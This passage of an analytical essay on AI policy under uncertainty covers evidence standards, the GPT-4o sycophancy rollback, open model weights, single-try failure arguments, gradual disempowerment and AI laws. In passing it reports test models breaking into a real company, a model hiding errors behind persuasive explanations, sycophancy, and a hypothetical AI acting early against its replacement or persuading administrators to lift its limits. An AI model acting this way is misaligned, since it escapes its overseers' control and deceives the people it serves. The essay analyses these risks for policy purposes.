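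Whether it is better to act now or wait depends on how likely the harm is to arrive before the evidence does. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a danger is real, and that an unnecessary precaution means a loss of 10. Waiting a year would show whether the danger is real, but if it is, there is a probability q that it causes a loss of 100 before the year ends. The average loss is 0.8 × 10 = 8 from acting now unnecessarily and 0.2 × q × 100 = 20q from waiting, so waiting is better only if q is below 0.4. Two people who agree on the danger and on the loss from an unnecessary precaution could still disagree about what to do because they disagree about q.

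The calculation also assumes that a year of waiting produces the evidence, which it may not. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make this point in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence but argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Tobacco companies around 1965 and fossil-fuel companies around 1985 called for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues therefore want AI regulation to aim first at finding and studying risks, and list 15 regulatory goals that would help.

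The testing incidents support this argument. The evidence existed from January, but it was in company transcripts that nobody had searched, so a government waiting for it would have learned nothing until somebody looked. The two historical cases are a more selective sample, because the danger was real in both. Biologists' fears about altered bacteria, by contrast, turned out to be largely unfounded, and someone who studied only cases like that might conclude that waiting is usually wise.

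Rishi Bommasani and colleagues took a related position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025). They want policy both to rest on evidence and to produce it, for example through testing before release, protection for outside researchers and monitoring of harm after release. Such measures allow the kind of agreement between people with different aims that Lindblom admired. Someone sceptical of catastrophe can support them because the findings might justify lighter rules, and someone alarmed can support them because the findings might justify stricter ones.

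Gathering evidence also has drawbacks. If companies had to report every odd action by a model, regulators could receive millions of trivial reports and miss the serious one, as Anthropic's reviewers did when they dismissed correct warnings. The approach also doesn't help someone who thinks that the first clear evidence will be the disaster. For Yudkowsky and Soares, q is close to 1, and better monitoring of ever stronger models would not change q much.

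### Models and laws on one calendar

Even prompt and accurate evidence is of little use to a legislature that takes years to respond. Fourie thinks AI systems change so fast that building a lasting regulatory regime is nearly impossible.

| Event | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Claude Opus 4.6 to release of Claude Fable 5 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Release of Claude Fable 5 to release of Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 2026 | 5 months |
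| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 to its discovery | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |
| California's frontier AI law, from introduction to taking effect | January 2025 | January 2026 | About 12 months |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to first duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | About 52 months |

At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release two or three major models in the time California took to make a law, and about eleven in the time the European Union took. The California figure understates the delay because it leaves out an earlier bill with similar aims. That bill reached the legislature in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September, so the whole effort took almost two years.

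The slow passage of the EU's AI Act had some benefit. The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models because few legislators had thought about them. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the text was still under negotiation, and legislators added such rules. If the EU had passed the law within a year, it would have had to start again to cover these models.

Laws also differ in how quickly they go out of date. A threshold in units of computation can lose its meaning within a few years, but a duty to report serious incidents also applies to later models. California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Because the period begins with discovery, such a deadline would not have shortened the seven months in which nobody knew of the January case, even if the 2026 break-ins had met the law's definition of a critical incident.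 A legislature that wants faster feedback has to require companies to look for incidents.

### How to tell whether feedback is good enough

An assessor could test a company's ability to find errors by inserting transcripts of known misbehaviour among ordinary ones and recording how many the company finds, and how soon. This would be a better test than a fall in reported incidents, which also occurs when companies stop looking. If the company found all of 60 varied examples, the assessor could be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one in twenty errors of that kind (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the examples should include some where the model's own explanation is persuasive, as Mythos 5's was.

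The time from an error to a correct public account of it also has to be shorter than the time between models, but in 2026 it was not. The earliest incident that Anthropic disclosed in July happened in April, and the company corrected its interpretation in September, five months after the incident. Discovering the incident took most of that time. Monitors that block an action as it happens could cut discovery time to seconds, and the revised account would then have come about seven weeks after the error.

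Companies' first interpretations should also usually hold up under closer study. If companies keep revising them in the more worrying direction, as Anthropic did, governments should discount early reassurance. Assessors could keep a public record of each company's first and later interpretations.

All these tests would have to cover models that companies use only internally. Otherwise a company could meet every standard for its public products while its strongest model went untested. Anthropic had never released the research model that broke into a real company in 2026.

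## Whether errors with frontier AI can be survived and corrected

Finding an error quickly helps only if people can still do something about it. They can undo a reversible error and return roughly to where they were. A permanent but survivable error cannot be fully undone, but people can repair some of the damage and decide differently next time. A final error takes away the chance to decide differently. Extinction would be final, and so might some outcomes in which everyone lives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls surviving people permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. People living under a dictatorship they might one day overthrow would not meet this definition.

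Disjointed incrementalism works well for reversible errors and can work for many permanent ones. It offers no way to deal with a final error, after which nobody can correct anything.

### An update withdrawn within days

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI rolled out the update over a Thursday and Friday. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

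Tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. It combined several changes that had each seemed beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

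OpenAI could reverse the update because it ran the model on its own computers and had kept the old version, but doing so could not undo every effect. For example, someone who had quit a job that Saturday with the model's encouragement would still have been out of work on Tuesday.

Leslie Pal identified the same ambiguity in Lindblom's theory in *Assessing incrementalism*, published in *Policy and Society* in 2011. Pal points out that remedying a decision differs from reversing it, and that Lindblom did not take pains to separate the two. Even small decisions attract "passionate partisans" who resist reversal. Lindblom's example of an easily reversed policy was a traffic engineer who makes streets one-way to relieve congestion. The engineer can turn the signs around, but shopkeepers who had gained passing trade might object. Pal also sees a possible contradiction, because if small steps add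 up to a large change, going back presumably becomes harder with each step.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

### Weights that nobody can take back

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in early November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Nobody has shown that this was an error. But if the model turns out to be dangerous, Moonshot can only take down the download page and publish something safer, because it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers.

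According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model's hacking ability grew during later training, and Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. As a precaution, it removed both before release and kept ordinary coding tasks. To measure the effect, it had models try to take control of programs with recently disclosed flaws. A version trained without the removals succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81 percent for the released version. The earlier Kimi K3 had managed 33.3 percent, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

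The removals therefore lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, but it still scored almost 48 points higher than its predecessor. An attacker who could try two unrelated flaws of this kind would succeed with at least one about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.19²), compared with 99 percent without the removals.

Moonshot argues in its defence that K3.1 Pro is still less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open access helps people who check old code for flaws. Attackers would gain little from a new open model if they could already use a better closed one. But a company that runs a closed model can watch for attacks and cut off the attacker, and nobody can do that once the attacker has downloaded a copy of an open model.

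Government testers examined Kimi K3 in July, before its weights were released. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it was well behind the best American models. It never gained full control in 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, whereas the most capable models did so in 20 on average. However, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and in one of ten runs it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that had no active defenders. In Moonshot's own test three months later, the successor's success rate was more than twice as high, so reassuring results for one open model may not hold for the next.

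Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. During those twelve days, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model. That was long enough to discover a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which took OpenAI three days, but probably not one that only a patient attacker would find. Once the weights are published, the main remedy is to repair the software that the model can exploit. Each repair works against every copy of the model but protects only those who install it.

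### The argument from a single try

The case for expecting an error that cannot be corrected rests on the limited number of attempts people get. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky does not claim that aligning a very powerful AI would be impossible with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He uses neural networks to show why retries matter. For decades researchers built them with sigmoids, S-shaped functions that make networks with many layers hard to train, before the ReLU became popular. The ReLU is simpler, replacing negative numbers with zero, and works better. Alignment may have equally simple solutions that people would find only after many failures.

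Developers can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower people. The methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so, in conditions no earlier test reproduced, because nobody could try again after a failure.

One reply is that capabilities grow by degrees, so developers can practice on weaker systems, finding and fixing faults in each generation before building the next. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* answers that gradual progress does not remove the difference between failures people can learn from and failures that kill them. Methods developed while failures are survivable must still work once a failure would be fatal.

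How much practice helps depends on how many faults appear early. Suppose a powerful system could have 20 dangerous flaws, each of which independently shows up in weaker systems with probability v. Developers fix every flaw they see, and any flaw that remains is fatal. The chance of success is

v²⁰

This is 36 percent if v is 0.95, 82 percent if it is 0.99 and 98 percent if it is 0.999. Someone who thinks practice reveals only 95 percent of flaws would therefore judge the same programme very differently from someone who thinks it reveals nearly all of them.

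Narayanan and Kapoor add that to do harm, an AI needs money, passwords or machines as well as intelligence, and that people can withhold these resources. If such limits prevented nine out of ten remaining flaws from causing disaster, the chance of success at v = 0.95 would rise from 36 to about 90 percent (0.995²⁰). This estimate assumes that the limits fail independently for each flaw. If a system could persuade an administrator to lift them, they would fail for every flaw at once. Companies also have a commercial reason to give AI agents more access, and in the testing incidents of 2026, models had internet access that their developer thought they lacked.

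Defences can also adapt. An AI that expected a newer model to replace it might act early, with only a 10 percent chance of success, which would warn people. They could then strengthen security and perhaps stop building such systems. But defences that had beaten a system with a 10 percent chance of success might not hold against one with a 95 percent chance.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks the evidence its title leads a reader to expect. The three founded Mechanize to automate work with AI, so they have an interest in the answer. Their complaint is still reasonable, because the argument from a single try shows why people couldn't correct a failure, but it doesn't show that failure is likely. The likelihood depends on quantities such as v, which nobody has measured.

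### What the risk estimates measure

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. Hubinger judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, so the estimate concerns systems that developers have not built yet. A constant risk of about 1 percent a year would add up to 10 percent in ten years, but a risk that depends on future systems would probably be lower at first and higher later.

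The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a much higher figure in 2024, estimating a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually hands control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction, in addition to the risk from other causes. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a number.

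These figures are hard to compare. Hubinger's covers one decade, Critch's covers one route to extinction, and Yudkowsky and Soares's assumes that someone builds superintelligence, so an average of the three would not estimate any of these risks. All are personal judgements about an event with no precedent.

Even rough estimates of the risk can lead people to support different policies. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the argument that it is hard to be more than 90 percent confident that a race to superintelligence would end well, which leaves a double-digit chance of ruin. Another participant replied that the book does not argue for a 10 percent chance. Someone who put the chance of ruin at 10 percent might support many partial precautions, while someone nearly certain of ruin would think only a halt could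 work.

### Losing influence by tolerable steps

Critch's estimate concerns a kind of final error that can happen without a failed attempt at control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people partly because people steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people. A government that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content, and soldiers can refuse an order. Pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of the American economy for over a century. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies and answer less to its citizens, as some governments funded by oil revenue do.

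Each step towards this outcome can be sensible. A company lets AI choose its suppliers because a competitor that did so cut its prices. A tax office automates refunds, and people get their money sooner. Attempts to repair the damage can move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to rely on a state that no longer depends on them.

Suppose people each year hand over 5 percent of the important decisions they still make and become slightly richer as a result. After 30 years, they make about 21 percent of the decisions they started with (0.95³⁰). If they need to control at least half of those original decisions to reverse the trend, they lose that ability in the fourteenth year, even though little has changed since the year before.

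Gradual losses are the hardest case for policymaking by small steps, because no single step looks like an error that someone should correct. Lindblom's official compares each option only with present policy, so the comparison leaves out every earlier loss. A government could partly make up for this by comparing its position every few years with its position at a fixed date in the past. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a related point about armed forces, where a subtle decline in human control might go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority.

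Some early evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude to find those that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not their own, or acting against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. Among conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate or severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of user who leaves feedback may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Such ratings had contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, so a company that used them to correct its model could make the problem worse.

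The study measured the potential for harm in single conversations, which is very different from a society losing influence over its government. Some users may also have good reasons to defer to an AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that the gradual scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a slow decline could stop or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but expected companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Workers have often won concessions from powerful employers, which gives Jedlička some support, but they could strike because their employers needed them. The objection is therefore convincing if people resist while others still depend on their work, but much less so if they wait until the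 losses are obvious.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy and of major company decisions, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, since a country that adopted them on its own could fall behind the others. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment.

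### A model release judged as an experiment

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel offers a more practical test for individual releases. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society and lists sixteen conditions for conducting that experiment responsibly. It starts from a dilemma that Collingridge described in 1980. People can easily change a technology when it is new, but they do not yet know its effects. By the time they do, the technology may be too entrenched to change. In response, van de Poel proposes introducing the technology gradually and keeping the ability to alter it.

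The conditions that matter most for correcting errors give different results for GPT-4o's update and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights:

| Condition | GPT-4o update | Kimi K3.1 Pro weights |
|---|---|---|
| Use other ways of learning first | Partly: OpenAI ran tests, but none for sycophancy | Partly: Moonshot tested hacking and offered the model in its apps |
| Monitor the effects | Yes | Only on Moonshot's own service |
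| Be able and willing to stop | Yes, within days | No |
| Contain the risks | Partly: OpenAI controlled the model but not what users did | No, once people have downloaded it |
| Scale up gradually | Barely: a small trial, then everyone in two days | Barely: twelve days in the apps, then anyone |
| Avoid lock-in | Yes: OpenAI kept the old version | No: old copies remain in use |
| Let affected people withdraw | Mostly: users could leave | No: targets of an attack cannot opt out |
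| Reverse harm or compensate for it | Partly | Difficult, because victims may not know which model an attacker used |

Publishing weights removes the early period in which a developer can still change the technology for everyone. Developers of hosted models keep that period but use little of it. If OpenAI had released its flattering update to 0.1 percent of users and doubled the number every week, the update would have reached everyone after ten weeks, and the flattery would probably have come to light while only a small fraction of users had it. But a company that spread every release over ten weeks could lose customers to one that did not. Competition therefore weakens developers' willingness to stop, which the condition requires along with the ability to do so.

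Van de Poel does not intend the conditions as a checklist, and allows stronger moral reasons to override any of them. Someone could defend publishing a powerful model's weights because it lets poorer countries and independent researchers use the model without a company's permission. This defence is much stronger for a survivable error than for a final one, after which nobody could monitor the model, stop it or compensate those harmed. If a system might overpower people, safety would depend almost entirely on containment and on what developers had learned beforehand.

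### The cost of holding back

Caution can also be an error. In 1999 the manufacturer of RotaShield, a vaccine against a diarrhoeal infection called rotavirus, withdrew it in the United States because it caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000. Rotavirus was then killing more than 400,000 young children a year, nearly all in poorer countries, where the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed that risk. Safer replacements became widely available only from 2006. If regulators delay AI systems that could speed up medical research, people could also die waiting for treatments, and nobody would be able to identify which deaths the delay had caused.

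Restrictions can be hard to undo as well. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023 and has since demolished parts of several plants. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the earlier closures had caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly through air pollution from the coal plants that replaced the lost electricity. A licensing system for AI would also gain defenders, including the officials who ran it and large companies that could afford licences that their smaller rivals could not. Wildavsky warned that attempts to prevent expected risks often reduce a society's ability to cope with unexpected ones.

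Most mistaken delays cause permanent losses, including deaths, but leave survivors who can lift the restriction. This favors caution if there is a real possibility of an error from which humanity could not recover. Suppose a two-year pause delays treatments that would save 50,000 lives a year, so 100,000 people die. Counting only people alive today, the pause would still save more lives in expectation than it lost if it reduced the chance of AI killing all 8 billion by more than 1 in 80,000.

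The same calculation would justify almost any restriction that someone thought might help, which is a good reason to distrust it. Nobody can measure a change in risk of 1 in 80,000, or even show that a particular pause would lower the risk rather than raise it by giving a less careful developer the lead. The comparison also changes if the restriction could become permanent, because a worldwide system for monitoring computers that nobody could dismantle might also take away people's influence.

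### Testing whether people could recover

Developers could test how much practice on weaker systems helps with stronger ones. They would finalize their alignment methods on one generation of models, apply them unchanged to the next, and have outsiders record whether each failure was of a kind already seen. If 300 varied failures included nothing new, that would give about 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in a hundred such failures are of a new kind (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Frequent new kinds of failure would support Yudkowsky's view. No such test could safely include a system able to overpower everyone, but researchers can approximate this by testing a strong model against much weaker monitors in a sealed environment.

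Before a developer publishes a model's weights, outside testers could receive a copy and try to restore the abilities the developer removed. If they could do so in a week for a few thousand dollars, removing those abilities would delay attackers very little. After publication, it would be useful to compare how long attackers take to exploit a newly disclosed flaw with how long most users take to install the repair.

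Testing for gradual disempowerment requires a different exercise, in which organisations try to take back work they have delegated to AI. A tax office could try processing refunds for a week without its AI system, and a company could have its managers choose suppliers again. If staff could no longer do the work, the delegation would already be hard to reverse, even if the contract allowed the organisation to cancel at any time.

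## Moves between quadrants and the policies that suit them

A decision can move from one quadrant to another while the same officials are working on it. As knowledge accumulates, a change that once looked reckless may become workable. An event may force a large change on people who understand no more than they did before. Many small steps may add up to a change that nobody would have accepted all at once.

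American smoking policy shows how small steps can add up. Congress required warnings on cigarette packets from 1966, banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio from 1971, and banned smoking on short domestic flights from 1988. States and cities raised taxes and gradually banned smoking in more kinds of buildings. The share of adults who smoked fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to about 12 percent in the early 2020s. The problem changed slowly, legislators had time to see what each measure did, and a mistaken rule about smoking on flights could not do much harm.

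Events can change policy much faster. Baumgartner (2012), in *Discrediting the Status Quo*, calls the idea that the status quo is unacceptable one of the most important in politics. Defenders of a policy can normally argue that it has worked over time and that fundamental change is too risky. A disaster can suddenly discredit that argument, but it doesn't show that any particular replacement will work.

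Congress passed the 1970 Clean Air Act amid intense public concern about pollution. The act required carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90 percent by the mid-1970s, although nobody yet had a proven way to do it. It pushed carmakers to fit catalytic converters from 1975, but regulators and Congress postponed the deadlines several times, and the full cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide took effect only in 1980 and 1981. Once public attention faded, officials went back to working in small steps.

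### Hayes and the rationalizing breakthrough

Braybrooke and Lindblom's category of understanding combined whether participants agree on goals with whether they know enough about causes to predict what a policy will do. The political scientist Michael Hayes separated these two questions and built his version of the typology from them.

| | Agreement on goals | Conflict over goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Adequate knowledge** | Officials can calculate, and a large change can work | People know what each policy would do but want different results |
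| **Inadequate knowledge** | People share an aim but don't know how to reach it | Ordinary incremental politics |

Hayes's version has no axis for the scale of change. Its two axes, agreement and knowledge, instead help to explain that scale. He expects large changes to last and work well mostly where long experience has produced both, and he calls such a change a rationalizing breakthrough. In Braybrooke and Lindblom's terms, the decision has moved from incremental politics to the mostly imaginary quadrant of large change and high understanding.

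American acid rain policy fits the idea well. Congress argued for most of the 1980s about how to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations. The Environmental Protection Agency had been trying limited forms of emissions trading since the mid-1970s, and in the 1980s it let refineries trade rights to put lead in petrol. Economists used this experience to persuade officials and legislators that trading could work. In 1990 Congress created a national market in sulphur permits and limited power stations to about half their 1980 emissions. The small trials had reduced pollution only a little, but they provided the knowledge for this much larger step.

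Large reforms also go ahead, or fail, without that foundation. President Clinton's health plan collapsed in 1994 although the public was anxious about health care. In *The Limits of Policy Change*, Hayes links the failure to the complexity of the issue and the difficulty of building a majority. Two years later, Congress ended the federal guarantee of cash support for poor families and set time limits on aid. Hayes calls this reform a calculated risk, since people still expected very different results from it, and asks who bore the risk. The question matters because legislators had much less to lose from the reform than a mother whose benefits stopped.

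### The lockdowns of early 2020

On 23 January 2020 China sealed off Wuhan, where doctors had identified a new coronavirus. European ministries were still handling the virus routinely, with travel advice, laboratory tests and contact tracing. Less than eight weeks later, France ordered almost everyone to stay at home. The French government had tried smaller steps, but they came too close together for anyone to judge their effects. It announced the closure of schools on 12 March, cafés and restaurants on 14 March, and most of public life on 16 March.

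The epidemic grew too fast for feedback to guide such steps. A person who caught the virus typically took about two weeks to become ill enough for hospital, and infections were doubling about every three days. Infections could have grown about 25-fold (2^(14/3)) before hospital admissions reflected one step. Officials also did not know how deadly the virus was or how many people already had it. Within weeks, a routine matter had become a large change under low understanding.

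Hafsi and Baba (2022), in *Exploring the Process of Policy Overreaction*, studied early pandemic decisions in China, France and Sweden, and concluded that most Western governments overreacted. In their account, fear built up and spread, governments copied one another, and the crisis became intractable. They draw on Braybrooke and Lindblom to argue that a fragmented, step-by-step process is best when causes are obscure, as they were at the time.

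That argument is based on how little officials understood and leaves out how fast infections were growing. Hafsi and Baba's claim that officials overreacted is also weaker than their description of how that happened. They wrote that deaths appeared well below the average of earlier pandemics, but the World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Deaths during lockdowns also cannot show how many people would have died without them. Sweden, which had no general lockdown, had far more deaths per person in 2020 than Norway or Finland, yet its excess mortality over the following years was among the lowest in Europe. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the countries and years chosen.

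The evidence that governments imitated one another is more useful. Copying a country that has already acted is sensible when nobody has a method, but if ten countries adopt the same measures in the same fortnight, they learn little about what would have happened otherwise. Sweden chose differently, which gave everyone a comparison, although Swedes bore the risk.

After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015, South Korea changed its law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. It approved a test for COVID-19 in early February 2020. It could then trace many infections, and it never imposed a national lockdown. France had also prepared, but its preparations had decayed. The state's stock of surgical masks, once around a billion, had fallen to little more than 100 million by early 2020.

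Governments gradually brought many decisions back to incremental politics. France began lifting its lockdown in May, with different rules for different regions. British researchers created a source of feedback during the crisis by starting a large trial of treatments in March. By June they had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

### A switch that governments had prepared

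The cryptography that protects much of the internet relies on mathematical problems that computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves, the two most common kinds of public-key cryptography. So in 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked researchers to propose replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Other cryptographers spent years attacking the proposals. In 2022 one broke Rainbow, a leading signature scheme, in a weekend on a laptop, and two others broke the encryption scheme SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST published its first three finished standards in August 2024.

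Governments therefore had a remedy ready when AI threatened the same systems in a different way. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

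The US government already knew, and on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators in its guidance to remove several unapproved encryption methods, and suggested larger versions of familiar algorithms as a stopgap for equipment they could not yet upgrade. Eight technology companies supported the faster move the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

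Much of the timetable already existed, so officials could bring forward a plan instead of inventing one. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for national security systems had to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Matishak and Martin describe an executive order from June 2026 that gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Otto describes the order more simply, as moving the overall deadline from 2035 to 2030.

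Preparation greatly improved their understanding of the remedy but did little to help the public understand the danger. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes experts trying to infer what had happened from the government's advice. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, suspected an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that one such curve was "broken", a word that cryptographers use more broadly than other people do.

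Secrecy also made the discovery harder for outsiders to check. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), about attacks Anthropic published in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green explained that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. A subtler improvement may need a formal proof, and experts must then check that the proof addresses the right claim. In December nobody outside a small group could run the code or check a proof, so most organisations had to change their systems on trust.

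They could do so because the response hardly depended on the details. An engineer can install the new standard without knowing whether an elliptic curve has failed or merely might. The switch can also proceed in stages, since browsers and servers that support both old and new methods can choose one when they connect. It is a large change that is fairly well understood, somewhat like Sweden's change to driving on the right. Because preparation let the change be divided into steps, organisations can use some of Lindblom's methods while carrying it out.

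Their understanding is still incomplete. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration could cost far more than a planned one and take important systems down. NIST (2026) asked for "urgency and care", and the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommended a measured approach for most users. Hospitals with old equipment and few engineers will find that balance much harder to strike than Anthropic will.

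Understanding of the remedy can also decline. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. In late November, the company published research on the lattice mathematics used in two of NIST's main standards. It reported no practical break, but became "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. NIST assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Organisations that can replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything around it are best placed to handle a further surprise.

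Green had been hopeful in a July passage that Willison (2026) quotes. The world was already replacing its cryptographic algorithms, so Green thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking them, unless it broke all the replacements too. This was partly luck, because governments had prepared for quantum computers and that preparation happened to help against AI. A weakness in the new standards would have been much harder to handle.

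Even good preparation cannot protect messages that an adversary has already copied. The mathematician Michele Mosca's rule is that data are at risk if

x + y > z

where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the switch will take and z is how long until someone can break the old method. Suppose medical records must stay secret for ten years, a hospital needs three years to switch, and a practical attack arrives in eight. Records sent just before the switch is complete would be exposed for the last five years of the period in which they should be secret. Even an instant switch would come too late for records sent yesterday. If the attack were fifteen years away, the hospital would have five years to switch. A faster migration reduces y, but an AI discovery can reduce z without warning.

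### Whether AI laws have grown with capabilities

Frontier AI has no comparable tested policy ready to replace the present one. Nobody has a standard for controlling systems far more capable than people, so an event that discredited present policy would leave governments closer to France's position in March 2020. A rationalizing breakthrough would also need experience that stays relevant. The EPA experimented with emissions trading for about fifteen years before the sulphur market, and at the 2026 pace a company would release around forty major models in that time. Officials can still learn things that remain useful after a model is replaced, such as how to run an incident-reporting system or check that a test environment is sealed.

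Laws could build up this experience, but they have taken effect unevenly so far. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the European Commission gained the power to fine the models' developers in August 2026. The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin that month. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because the technical standards companies needed were late. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to start them in December 2027 for most of these uses and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys.

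The postponement is almost the reverse of the cryptography case, where the standards came first and the deadlines then moved earlier. But the postponement mainly delayed rules for particular uses of AI and left the duties for the most capable models in place, so it is weak evidence that Europe has retreated on frontier risks.

California's second attempt to regulate frontier AI was a smaller step than its first. Its 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and banned the release of any model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. The law that followed in September 2025, SB 53, relies mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers.

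New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that also banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

| Measure | Main duty for frontier developers | Position in December 2026 |
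|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | Report very large training runs and the results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Release no model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce severe risks | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | In force |
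| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with faster reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Congress may take a larger step. A September 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying a system. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft under which the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced, and a new law would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

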